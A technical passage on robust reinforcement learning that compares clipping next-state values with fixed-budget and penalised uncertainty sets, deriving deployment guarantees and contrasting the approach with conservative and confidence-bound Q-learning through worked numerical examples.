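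The expression E_P0[min(V, c)] − σ(c − V_min) equals the worst-case mean if states with value above c have total probability at most σ and states with value c or more have at least σ. An adversary that can move at most σ of probability lowers the mean most by moving all the probability above c to a state with value V_min, then moving the rest of its limit from states with value exactly c. The same distribution is optimal for an adversary that has no limit but incurs a penalty of c − V_min per unit moved, because moving probability from states with value exactly c lowers the mean by as much as it raises the penalty. For this second adversary, the mean plus the penalty is E_P0[min(V, c)]. The penalty is σ(c − V_min), so subtracting it leaves the worst-case mean.

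In the example with values 10, 4 and 0 and σ = 0.1, the best c is 10, which gives 6.2 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.2. With σ = 0.6, the best c is 4, which gives 3.2 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8. Both results match the direct calculation for the TV ball. The best c depends on both the radius and the next-state distribution, so it generally differs between state-action pairs.

Jiao and Li use such thresholds to build the worst-case distribution in their robust Q-learning. When the observed next state is worth more than the threshold for that state-action pair, they replace it with the worst state. When it is worth exactly the threshold, they make this replacement only with a probability chosen to use up the budget. In the example with σ = 0.1, they would replace the state worth 10 one time in five, which moves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of probability to the worst state.

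Unlike the fixed-budget formula, a plain cap omits the term σ × (c − V_min) and uses one c for all state-action pairs. Omitting the term has little effect on its own. If λ is the same for every pair, the term always equals σλ. In a continuing task, subtracting this constant at every step lowers all values and the cap V_min + λ by the same amount, so the best actions stay the same.

Using a single c can change the policy. With a TV ball of radius 0.09 around both of the robot's paths, the worst-case values were 0.810 for the ledge and 0.778 for the inland path. The fixed-budget formula gives the same values with a threshold of 1 for the ledge and 0.95 for the inland path.

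With a plain cap of 0.9 on both paths, the values are

Ledge: 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.802

Inland: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.810

The robot with the cap goes inland. Early and late deliveries are both worth more than 0.9, so the cap removes the difference between them, and the paths then differ only in the 0.01 chance of a fall that the robot saw in training. The robot with the fixed budget takes the ledge, because its adversary can move only 0.09 of probability, which leaves most of the benefit of arriving early.

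The two methods nevertheless give the start state the same value, 0.810. Researchers often justify replacing a budget with a penalty by citing a theorem from *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The theorem states that, for a given starting distribution, every budget has a penalty weight that gives the same optimal value, and vice versa. It assumes a smoother measure of distance than total variation, such as the chi-square divergence. The theorem equates only the optimal values, and the robot example shows that under total variation two methods can agree on that value and still recommend different policies. The penalised method's value also includes the penalty for the adversary's changes to the dynamics.

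Tang and colleagues cite the theorem more broadly, as an equivalence between the two kinds of robust value function. In their experiments on a small linear problem and an American put option, the two approaches gave equivalent policies when the penalties were suitably chosen. The robot example is consistent with this finding, since any cap above about 0.96 sends the robot along the ledge, as the fixed budget does. But any such cap gives the start state a value of at least 0.855, while the fixed budget gives it 0.810. The penalty that matches the fixed budget's policy is therefore different from the one that matches its value.

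Yang and colleagues had a computational reason to prefer a fixed penalty to a fixed budget. With a fixed budget, the agent must also search for the multiplier on the budget constraint, and the gradients in that search can be unbounded, so stochastic gradient methods may fail to converge. A fixed penalty removes that multiplier from the search. Tang and colleagues report that the penalised TV version takes much less computing time for a related reason. It needs only the smallest value, whereas earlier algorithms for fixed budgets searched for a separate threshold for each component of their linear model at every step.

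### Other penalties and the reach of the adversary

The clipping identity is one case of a general formula that Yang and colleagues use. They measure the change in probabilities by an f-divergence, the average under P0 of f(P/P0) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The minimum of E_P[V] plus λ times this divergence is then

max over η of { η − λ × E_P0[ f*((η − V)/λ) ] }

Here η is a free number, and f*(t) is the largest value of tx − f(x) over x ≥ 0. For total variation, f(x) = |x − 1|/2, so f*(t) is −½ for t below −½, equals t for t between −½ and ½, and is infinite for t above ½. Substituting this turns the expression in braces into E_P0[min(V, η + λ/2)] when η ≤ V_min + λ/2. This average grows with η, so the best choice is the largest permitted value, η = V_min + λ/2, which again gives a cap of V_min + λ.

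In this derivation, V_min is the smallest value among the next states that are possible under P0, because Yang and colleagues set the divergence to infinity when the adversary introduces a new outcome. The inland path has only one outcome in training, so its cap would be 0.95 + λ and would never take effect. Tang and colleagues instead use the smallest value over all states, which lets the adversary send the robot off the cliff from the inland path. A single cap for every state-action pair can be interpreted the same way. In a large problem, the worst state may be one that no action could reach from the current state, in which case the agent prepares for a physically impossible jump.

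Tang and colleagues consider unrealistic transitions a weakness of penalised models and propose to let the adversary change only the underlying distributions that the kernel mixes, as in the r-rectangular sets. With a TV penalty, this restriction does not change the target at all. The capped average is linear in the probabilities, so capping within each underlying distribution and then mixing gives the same number as capping the mixture. The restriction can make a difference with a KL penalty, where the corresponding formula is not linear:

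min over P of { E_P[V] + λ × KL(P, P0) } = −λ × log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)]

With values 10, 4 and 0 and λ = 20, this equals 5.78. The adversary is the same as for the KL ball of budget 0.021, which lowered the mean to 5.36, but the penalty now adds 20 × 0.021 = 0.42. This adversary reweights every outcome smoothly, so it has no threshold.

With a chi-square penalty, the target is the maximum over c of E_P0[min(V, c)] − Var_P0[min(V, c)]/(4λ), which is the average capped value minus a multiple of its variance. The agent has to search for c, so among these penalties only TV and KL give a target without an inner optimisation.

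These models all penalise the adversary for departing from P0, but their names differ. Yang and colleagues call theirs penalised robust Markov decision processes, and Zhang, Hu and Li call theirs soft robust. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) uses "robust φ-regularised", and Tang and colleagues use "robust regularised".

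### Risk aversion and regularisation

The capped average also describes an agent that trusts its transition probabilities but dislikes risk. A convex risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain outcome and satisfies these conditions:

- If every outcome gets better or stays the same, the risk does not rise.
- Adding a sure amount m to every outcome lowers the risk by m.
- The risk of an average of two uncertain outcomes is at most the average of their risks.

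By a classical duality theorem, every convex risk measure comes from a game like the one above. The risk is the largest value, over all distributions P, of the expected loss under P minus a penalty that depends on P. With the penalty λ × TV(P, P0), the risk is the negative of the capped average with cap V_min + λ. With a KL penalty, it is the entropic risk measure, which economists and control engineers use to model risk aversion.

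Zhang, Hu and Li extend this from a single gamble to a whole decision process. An agent that applies a convex risk measure to the next-state value at every step has the same value function and best policy as an agent that plays against the corresponding penalised adversary. Earlier equivalence results for the Markov risk measure, a standard formulation, generally needed an uncertainty set that changed with the agent's policy. Zhang, Hu and Li avoid this by slightly changing how they calculate the risk of a randomised policy. Their definition agrees with the standard one for deterministic policies.

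The coherent risk measures behind fixed uncertainty sets have an additional property that the capped average lacks: doubling all the outcomes doubles the risk. With λ = 6, doubling the values 10, 4 and 0 to 20, 8 and 0 raises the capped average from 4.2 to 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8, not 8.4. Because λ is in the same units as the value function, it must be rescaled whenever the rewards are. A radius σ has no units, so it doesn't need rescaling.

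A cap fixed at an absolute level c also violates the condition on sure amounts. If every outcome rises by 1, to 11, 5 and 1, the average capped at 6 rises only from 4.2 to 4.7. With λ fixed, the cap would rise to 7 and the average to 5.2. The constant cap therefore corresponds to a convex risk measure only after one finds the fixed point and reads λ from it, and adding a constant to all rewards can change both λ and the policy.

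Clipping is also a form of regularisation, which in machine learning means adding a term to an objective to discourage extreme solutions. One can write the capped average as the ordinary average minus the expected excess over the cap:

E_P0[min(V, c)] = E_P0[V] − E_P0[max(V − c, 0)]

In the example, the excess is 4 with probability 0.5, so the agent subtracts 2 from 6.2.

In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) study when a robust Bellman operator equals the ordinary one minus such a term. If only the rewards are uncertain, the term depends on the policy alone. For instance, if the vector of rewards for the actions in a state may be wrong by up to a distance α, the agent subtracts α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is greatest when the agent always takes the same action, so subtracting it favours policies that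 spread probability over several actions. The entropy bonus in many popular algorithms also corresponds to a set of uncertain rewards, although that set depends on the policy.

Derman and colleagues find that regularising the policy alone accounts for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain transition probabilities, which require a regularisation term that also depends on the value function. The expected excess over the cap meets this requirement because it depends on the next-state values, but it arises from a different problem. Derman and colleagues start from a fixed uncertainty set, and their regularised value is the true worst-case return over that set, whereas the clipped value still includes the adversary's penalties.

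## What the threshold protects and what it costs

The clipped value of a policy includes the adversary's penalties, so the agent's actual return after deployment may be lower. But the penalty for a shift of known size is easy to bound, and subtracting that bound from the clipped value gives a guaranteed minimum return under that shift.

### The deployment guarantee

Take a fixed policy with clipped value function U, so that U(s) = r + γ × E_P0[min(U, c)], where r is the reward for the policy's action in s. Let V_min be the smallest value of U, and let c be at least V_min. Suppose the kernel in use is P, and every next-state distribution is within σ of its nominal counterpart in total variation. By the clipping identity, E_P0[min(U, c)] is at most E_P[U] + σ(c − V_min), so

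U(s) ≤ r + γ × E_P[U] + γσ(c − V_min)

The policy's true value under P satisfies V_P(s) = r + γ × E_P[V_P]. Let D be the largest amount by which U exceeds V_P in any state. Subtracting the two lines gives D ≤ γD + γσ(c − V_min), and therefore, in every state,

V_P(s) ≥ U(s) − γσ(c − V_min)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, σ = 0.01 and c − V_min = 6, the true value is at most 0.54 below the clipped value.

The deduction of 0.54 assumes that every transition has shifted by the full 0.01. The clipped value is the minimum, over all kernels, of the return plus the discounted penalties, so the return under P is at least the clipped value minus the discounted penalties for P. If only a tenth of the discounted steps happen where the dynamics have changed, the deduction is 0.054.

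The clipped guarantee holds for shifts of any size but gets weaker in proportion to σ, whereas a guarantee from a fixed uncertainty set applies only up to a limit. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the learned policy earns at least its computed robust value, with no deduction, if the shift stays below such a limit. The paper measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the states are as well as how much probability moves between them.

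The cap can also reduce the agent's return when the environment does not change. Let V_max be the highest value of any state under the ordinary optimal policy. Clipping lowers that policy's value only once it first reaches a state worth more than c, which the target counts as c. That state is at least one step ahead, so the reduction is at most γ(V_max − c). The clipped agent's policy has a clipped value at least as high as the optimal policy's clipped value, and its ordinary value is at least as high as its clipped value. In the training environment, it therefore earns at most γ(V_max − c) less than the optimal policy. For the robot with a cap of 0.9, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the actual loss from going inland is 0.036.

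### The best cap for a given shift

Suppose a fishing boat's catch is worth 10 on a good day, 4 on a fair day and 0 on a bad day. Each day is good, fair or bad with probability 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, regardless of the day before, so a good day is worth 10 more than a bad one. With γ = 0.9, the clipped value on a bad day, V_min, is 9 times the average of min(catch, c − V_min). The table lists V_min for several caps c, and the guaranteed return for three sizes of shift.

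| c − V_min | Cap c | Clipped value on a bad day | Guarantee, σ = 0.01 | Guarantee, σ = 0.1 | Guarantee, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 54.90 | 46.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 43.8 | 37.8 | 37.26 | 32.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 28.44 | 25.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 14.22 | 12.6 | 3.6 |

A lower cap reduces both the clipped value and the deduction for a shift. In the first row the cap has no effect, because even a good day is worth no more than 65.8. This row gives the best guarantee for the two smaller shifts, while a cap of 32.8 gives the best guarantee for a shift of 0.6.

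Raising c − V_min by one unit increases the capped daily average by the probability that a day is worth more than the cap, and increases the daily deduction by σ. The cap should therefore rise as long as the total probability of outcomes above it exceeds σ. For the boat, the cap should drop below the value of a good day only if σ exceeds 0.5. In larger problems, these probabilities differ between states, so the best single cap is a compromise. For a fixed policy, the guarantee is always a concave function of c, so it rises to a peak or plateau and then falls. A larger σ never moves the peak to a higher cap.

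For small shifts, a cap improves the guarantee when the policy's value depends on rare windfalls. Suppose the boat also has a daily chance of 0.005 of salvaging a wreck worth 1,000. Raising c − V_min from 10 to 1,000 would add 0.005 × 990 = 4.95 to the capped daily average, but at σ = 0.01 it would add 9.9 to the deduction. A shift of 0.01 is enough to eliminate the chance of salvage, so the designer gets a better guarantee by leaving the wreck out.

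### When the cap changes a decision

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a state worth 6. Both give the same immediate reward. The average next-state values are 9 and 6, so an ordinary agent takes the risky action. If next-state values are capped at c, with c between 6 and 10, the averages become 0.9c and 6, and the agent switches to the safe action when c falls below 6/0.9, or about 6.67. If c is below 6, the averages are 0.9c and c, so the agent still prefers the safe action.

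In general, the cap reverses the preference when it lowers the favoured action's value by more than it lowers the rival's, and the difference exceeds the favoured action's lead. Here the lead is 3 and the cap removes 0.9 × (10 − c) from the risky action. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar condition for training against an attacker of limited strength. The attacker must leave a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and ordinary return achievable. Apart from a correction term, the preference reverses when the safe action's worst-case advantage exceeds α/(1 − α) times what it gives up in ordinary conditions. With α = 0.3, the advantage must exceed 43 per cent of that loss. A designer can set this ratio directly by choosing α, whereas with a cap it depends on the values of the outcomes.

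Switching to the safe action helps only if the shift is large. If the shift affects the risky action alone, its chance of success has to fall from 0.9 to below 0.6 before the safe action is better. If both actions lose the same probability σ to the state worth 0, their averages are 9 − 10σ and 6 − 6σ, and the risky action stays better until σ reaches 0.75. A cap of 6.5 therefore gives up 3 units of next-state value in the training environment to protect against shifts of more than 0.3, which is too much to give up if the designer expects shifts of about 0.1.

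### Differences that the cap hides

If values are capped at 6, two actions with sure outcomes worth 10 and 7 are tied. An agent that picks the second loses 3 in the training environment. It also does worse under any shift that lowers the probability of both outcomes by the same amount, so it gets no protection in return for the loss.

Policies can also tie in worst-case value under a fixed uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, where the agent starts in the first and earns rewards only in the second. One action is twice as likely as the other to reach the second state, but the uncertainty set includes a kernel under which neither action reaches it, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Abate and colleagues propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one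 that no other policy dominates. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists and find one with little more computation than ordinary robust value iteration.

Their rule settles the two-state example, but if the adversary may choose any kernel, it doesn't settle the tie between 10 and 7. A shift that affects only the first action could make the second one better, so neither action dominates. A simpler remedy is to learn a second Q-table with ordinary targets and use it to break ties. Since estimation errors make exact ties unlikely, the agent would have to treat small differences in clipped value as ties too.

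Outcomes below the cap have the opposite problem, because the agent distinguishes between them but does not account for the danger of a shift. With V_min = 0 and a cap of 6, the adversary never moves probability away from a state worth 4, because the penalty exceeds the resulting loss in value. Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 4 and another to a state worth 3.9. The clipped agent takes the first, as an ordinary agent would. If a shift then sends it to the state worth 0 one time in ten, it averages 3.6, when the second action would still have given it 3.9 if the shift did not affect that action.

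The guarantee still holds here, since 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.4 is below 3.6. But it subtracts the same 0.6 from the values of both actions, so it cannot affect the choice between them.

If the cap is at or below V_min, the agent chooses actions by immediate reward alone. With a cap of 0, for example, the risky and safe actions are tied.

### The budget that a cap implies

Under a single cap c, the adversary moves the nominal probability of next states worth more than c, so the amount varies between state-action pairs. The table compares a cap of 6 with a fixed budget of σ = 0.1, under which the threshold varies instead. The worst state is worth 0.

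| Next-state values and probabilities | Probability moved at c = 6 | Threshold at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.9), 0 (0.1) | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 (0.5), 4 (0.3), 0 (0.2) | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10 (0.01), 0 (0.99) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 7 (1.0) | 1.0 | 7 |
| 4 (1.0) | 0 | 4 |

The last column gives the thresholds that Jiao and Li use to build the worst case for a fixed budget. A cap of 6 implies a budget of 1 for a sure outcome worth 7 and a budget of 0 for a sure outcome worth 4. The physics of the two transitions may not justify this difference.

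Unequal budgets can be reasonable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) takes an uncertainty set in which the actions in a state share one budget and breaks it up into many sets, each with a separate radius for every state-action pair. The adversary then chooses the most damaging way to divide the shared budget. A cap sets no total budget, so the adversary moves all the probability on values above c at every state-action pair.

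Schott and colleagues argue that attacks of a fixed strength are too destructive in some states and too weak in others. If a narrow bridge is the only way to the goal, a strong attack on the bridge makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing useful. If there is also a slightly longer route, a strong attack near the bridge teaches the agent to take that route instead. In their grid-world example, robust value iteration with a large uncertainty set produced an agent that avoided the path to the goal, while their method, with α = 0.3, produced one that reached the goal.

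A cap implies large budgets on such a bridge, but the agent may still cross. Suppose crossing leads to a goal worth 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise to a fall worth 0, and the agent can instead stop and collect an immediate reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, a TV budget of 0.9 lowers the value of crossing to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent stops. With a cap of 6, the adversary moves even more probability, 0.95, but the penalty for moving it keeps the value of crossing at 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, so the agent crosses.

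### Reward units, offsets and remaining time

Changing the units of reward can change which action a clipped agent chooses, even though the problem is the same. At a cap of 8, the risky action has a capped average of 7.2 and beats the safe action's 6. If the designer doubles all rewards and leaves the cap at 8, the risky action yields 20 or 0 and the safe one yields 12. The capped averages are now 7.2 and 8, so the agent chooses the safe action.

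Adding a constant to the rewards has a similar effect. In a continuing task with γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 at every step raises all values by 10. The risky action now leads to 20 or 10 and the safe one to 16, so a cap of 8 reduces all three values to 8 and removes the difference between the actions. Setting the cap at V_min + λ avoids this because the cap rises with the values. With λ = 8 the cap becomes 18, the capped averages are 17.2 and 16, and the risky action is better by 1.2, as before.

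This rule does not remove the dependence on reward units, because λ is itself an amount of reward. A designer could address both problems by setting the cap at a fixed fraction of the way from the smallest value to the largest. At 80 per cent, the cap is 8 in the original problem and 16 after the doubling, and the agent takes the risky action in both cases. The operator is still a contraction, because changing every value by at most d changes this cap by at most d.

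Any rule based on V_min is sensitive to a single state with a very low value. Suppose some state is worth −100, although neither action leads there in training. With λ = 8, the cap falls to −92, and the risky and safe actions are tied. If the designer keeps the cap at 8 instead, c − V_min becomes 108, and the deduction for a shift of 0.01 rises to 9.72. Yang and colleagues avoid this by taking V_min only over the next states possible under P0, but the guarantee then covers only shifts that introduce no new outcomes.

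In an episodic task, the right cap also depends on how much time is left, and a fixed cap has no effect near the end. Panaganti and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, use one λ for the whole episode. With a total variation penalty, this lowers the cap as values shrink towards the end, but not always by enough to have an effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two states can differ in value by more than 5 with five steps left, so neither λ = 5 nor a fixed cap of 5 has any effect there. A λ proportional to the remaining steps would keep the cap active throughout.

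### How to choose the cap

One objection to the threshold c is that it is a tuning parameter with no physical meaning. The radius σ is a probability, so an engineer can estimate it by counting slips on dry and wet ledges and finding, for example, that rain moves 0.09 of probability from success to failure. The threshold can't be measured this way, and its best value depends on the units of reward.

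The usual reply is that σ is rarely known either. A single radius has to cover every state and action, including untested ones, under conditions that have not yet occurred. When the uncertainty comes from limited data, Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius for each transition to the number of times it was observed. A fixed cap is the same for a transition observed ten times as for one observed ten thousand times. But this advantage of σ mostly disappears when the dynamics shift at test time, because the size of that shift cannot be estimated from the training data.

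A designer with a simulator of plausible changes can tune either parameter by trial. Two studies that tuned a radius found that larger shifts require larger radii. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small radius was enough for a simulated hopping robot under weak test noise but too small under strong noise. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical treatment policies. Training at a radius of 0.25 gave an outcome of 46.57 months under shifts of that size, compared with 39.12 months for ordinary training. For a cap, the guarantee implies that larger shifts require a lower c.

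Without such a simulator, the designer can still compare caps by training one policy for each and calculating each policy's guarantee over a range of σ, as in the table for the boat. This uses only data from the training environment, although errors in the estimates of U and V_min carry over into the result. The designer still needs a rough idea of σ to choose between the policies, but c no longer needs a physical meaning of its own.

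Another approach replaces σ with a target return. In *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) let the user specify the return that the policy should achieve under uncertainty. Their policies met targets much higher than the best worst-case return of a robust Markov decision process. A method in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) picks the action that still meets the target under the widest range of perturbations, and it doesn't require knowing the adversary's budget.

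The same idea works for a cap. If the target τ is below U, the guarantee promises at least τ for every shift up to

σ = (1 − γ)(U − τ) / (γ(c − V_min))

and the designer picks the cap that makes this σ largest. For the boat on a bad day with a target of 5, the cap of 65.8 covers shifts up to 0.56, the cap of 43.8 up to 0.61, and the cap of 32.8 up to 0.66. With a target of 30, the cap of 65.8 covers shifts up to 0.29 and the cap of 43.8 only up to 0.14. A boat owner who needs 30 to stay in business should therefore leave the values unclipped, while one who could survive on 5 gets more protection from a cap.

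## Other kinds of clipping and conservatism in Q-learning

Several well-known Q-learning methods also clip a quantity or lower an estimate, but most of them guard against errors in learning, so an agent that uses them can be as vulnerable to a change in dynamics at test time as an ordinary agent. Two useful points of comparison with the clipped operator are whether the lowered value is a worst case over transition kernels and whether any pessimism remains with unlimited data from the training environment.

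| Method | Value target | Guards against | Worst case over kernels? | Pessimism with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped operator, c below some optimal values | r + γ min(V(s′), c) | Changed dynamics | Yes, including the adversary's penalty | Remains |
| Clipping at a valid bound | Ordinary target; the new entry may not exceed U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) | Slow or unstable learning | No | None |
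| Clipped double Q-learning | r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) | Overestimation | No | Vanishes in a table |
| Conservative Q-Learning | Ordinary target − α(π/π_β − 1) | Actions that are rare in the data | No | Remains while α is fixed |
| Lower-confidence-bound Q-learning | Ordinary target − b_n | Too few observations | Roughly, over a set that shrinks | Vanishes |

Here π is the policy being learned, π_β is the policy that collected the data, and n is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data.

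### Clipping at a valid bound

Clipping Q-values at a known upper bound on Q* does not change the solution. Let U(s,a) be at least Q*(s,a) for every state and action, such as 1/(1 − γ) when rewards are at most 1. If every updated entry above U(s,a) is lowered to U(s,a), Q* is still a fixed point because it never exceeds U, and it is the only one because the update is still a contraction. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for clipping from above and below in soft Q-learning, a variant that penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. An earlier version, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023), presents its approach as applicable to standard Q-learning too.

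Any table Q, however poor, provides such bounds. Apply the Bellman operator T once and let δ be the largest change in any entry, TQ − Q. The second application then raises no entry by more than γδ, the third by no more than γ²δ, and so on. These later rises sum to at most γδ/(1 − γ), so

Q*(s,a) ≤ (TQ)(s,a) + γδ/(1 − γ)

The smallest change gives a lower bound in the same way. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 and returns to work with probability 0.5, suppose the first guess is 8 for the running state and 7 for the broken one. One application of the operator gives 8.11 and 6.75, so the changes are 0.11 and −0.25. The true value is then between 5.86 and 9.10 for the running state, and between 4.50 and 7.74 for the broken state. The true values are 8.59 and 7.03. The general upper bound of 1/(1 − γ) is looser, at 10 for both states.

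Adamczyk and colleagues tested clipping in small mazes. When they recomputed the bounds from the current Q-table during training, the agent learned faster than without clipping in every maze, but the constant bounds helped less.

A cap c on the next-state value is also harmless if no state has an optimal value above c, because the adversary in the clipping identity then changes nothing. Clipping can therefore speed up learning if c is above the highest optimal value, or make the policy more cautious if c is below it.

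With neural networks, one can't check every state and action, so Adamczyk and colleagues estimate the largest and smallest changes from a batch of stored transitions. If the batch misses the largest change, the estimated upper bound may fall below Q*, and clipping to that bound then lowers correct values. In their theory, the batch size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the state and action spaces.

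### The smaller of two estimates

The maximum in the Q-learning target tends to pick an action whose value the agent has overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 6 with probability 0.75 and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5. The update then passes this error back to earlier states.

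Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in 2018, trains two value estimates and uses the smaller one in the target. For example, say two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate of each action is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability. If the agent picks the action with the higher first estimate and uses that estimate in the target, the target averages 5.5, an overestimate of 0.5. The smaller of the two estimates for that action is 6 with probability 0.375 and 4 otherwise, so it averages 4.75, an underestimate of 0.25. An underestimate usually does less harm, because the agent is less likely to choose an action that looks worse than it is.

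Both estimates are for the same transition kernel. In the tabular case, with suitable learning rates and enough visits to every state-action pair, they converge to Q*, so taking the smaller one no longer adds pessimism. Both estimates for the ledge would be 0.891, and the robot would still take it in the rain. Neural networks may keep disagreeing however much data they are trained on, but their disagreement measures how hard the values are to fit and has no particular connection with slippery ground.

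### Actions that the dataset lacks

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. If it overestimates an action that the dataset lacks, no later experience corrects the error. Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and co-authors introduced in 2020, addresses this by changing the loss. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

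½ × average of (Q − target)² + α × (average Q under π − average Q under π_β)

The first term is the usual squared error. The second lowers the values of actions that the learned policy prefers and raises those of actions in the dataset. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the update

Q(s,a) = ordinary target − α × ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose the robot's dataset contains nine inland walks for every walk along the ledge, the current policy takes each path half the time, and α is 0.01. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the ledge, whose value falls from 0.891 to 0.851. For the inland path it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the value rises from 0.855 to 0.859, so the inland path now has the higher value. If the proportions are reversed, the values become 0.895 for the ledge and 0.815 for the inland path. The chance of a slip is the same in both cases. Conservative Q-Learning therefore favours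 the path that is more common in the dataset, even if it is the dangerous one.

More data in the same proportions would leave these numbers unchanged, so the pessimism persists unless the designer reduces α. But this pessimism is not a worst case over transition kernels, because the penalty does not depend on where an action leads. Averaged over the policy's actions, the penalty equals α times the chi-square divergence between π and π_β, which depends only on the policy. Derman and colleagues found that such penalties account for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain transitions.

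Conservative Q-Learning can lower values too far. Kim and Oh address this in Conservative Peng's Q(λ), which keeps the penalty but replaces the one-step target with a weighted average of n-step targets from the recorded trajectories. The n-step target has weight (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), where λ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the adversary's penalty. Without the conservative penalty, the fixed point is the value of a mixed policy that follows the data-collecting policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Mixing in the data-collecting policy keeps the estimates closer to what the data support, so a mild penalty is enough.

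Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the data collector if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. Their bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy includes a term that grows with λ and with the distance between the optimal policy and the data collector's, so a large λ suits data from a near-optimal policy. They report higher scores than one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and less sensitivity to α. The method has no dynamics adversary. Even with unlimited data, a fixed λ keeps its policy leaning towards the data collector's, whether or not the dynamics change.

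### A penalty that shrinks with data

Lower-confidence-bound Q-learning subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the dataset contains a state-action pair. In an episodic problem with K recorded episodes of H steps, the target is

r + V(s′) − b_n, with b_n = c_b × √( H³ log²(SAKH/δ) / n )

Here c_b is a constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. A pair that occurs four times as often gets half the penalty. With high probability, the resulting values are below the true ones, so the agent avoids actions that look good only because of a few lucky outcomes.

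Suppose the total deduction from a path's value is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of walks along that path in the dataset. If the dataset contains 100 ledge walks and 10,000 inland walks, the deductions are 0.05 and 0.005. The values are then 0.841 for the ledge and 0.850 for the inland path, so the robot goes inland. If the dataset contained 10,000 walks of each kind, the ledge's value would be 0.886 and the robot would take the ledge.

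This penalty, b_n, covers the worst case over all kernels within b_n/(γ × gap) of the nominal one, where the gap is the difference between the best and worst state values. This distance is 0.056 for 100 ledge walks and 0.0056 for 10,000, while rain moves the kernel by 0.09. As with Iyengar's statistical budget, the set of kernels shrinks as data accumulate, and so does the protection against rain.

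### Separate allowances for scarce data and changed dynamics

The observed frequencies may differ from the nominal kernel, which may differ from the kernel the agent meets in use. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the observed frequencies to the kernel in use is at most the sum of these two distances. If the agent walks along the ledge 100 times in dry weather, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never slips, and the observed frequencies are then off by 0.01. After 10,000 dry walks the typical error is about 0.001, but rain still adds 0.09.

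A confidence penalty just large enough to account for rain at 100 walks will be too small at 10,000. A fixed allowance accounts for rain at any sample size, but it does not adjust for how well the data cover each path.

Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, propose a "double-pessimism principle" that deducts both allowances in one Q-learning update:

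Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s,a) + η × [ r(s,a) + γV(s′) − γκ(V) − b_n ]

The term b_n is the confidence penalty, and κ(V) accounts for changed dynamics. κ(V) must be large enough that the average of V(s′) − κ(V) under P0 is no higher than the worst-case mean over the uncertainty set. The agent uses a lower bound instead of the exact worst case, and it can compute this bound from one observed next state and its own values. It therefore stores only SA entries, while a method that estimates the kernel stores S²A.

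For a total variation ball of radius σ, their general formula gives

κ(V) = σ × (V_max − V_min)

where V_max is the highest value of any state. In the example with values 10, 4 and 0 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a radius of 0.1 gives κ = 1 and a mean of 5.2, the exact worst case. A radius of 0.6 gives 6.2 − 6 = 0.2, below the true worst case of 0.8. The formula takes probability 0.6 from a state that has only 0.5, which leaves it with −0.1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may solve a relaxed problem of this kind, and say that the relaxation has no effect when the radius is small. But if some state has the highest value and an action never leads there, the formula gives it a negative probability at any positive radius. Most large problems contain such pairs.

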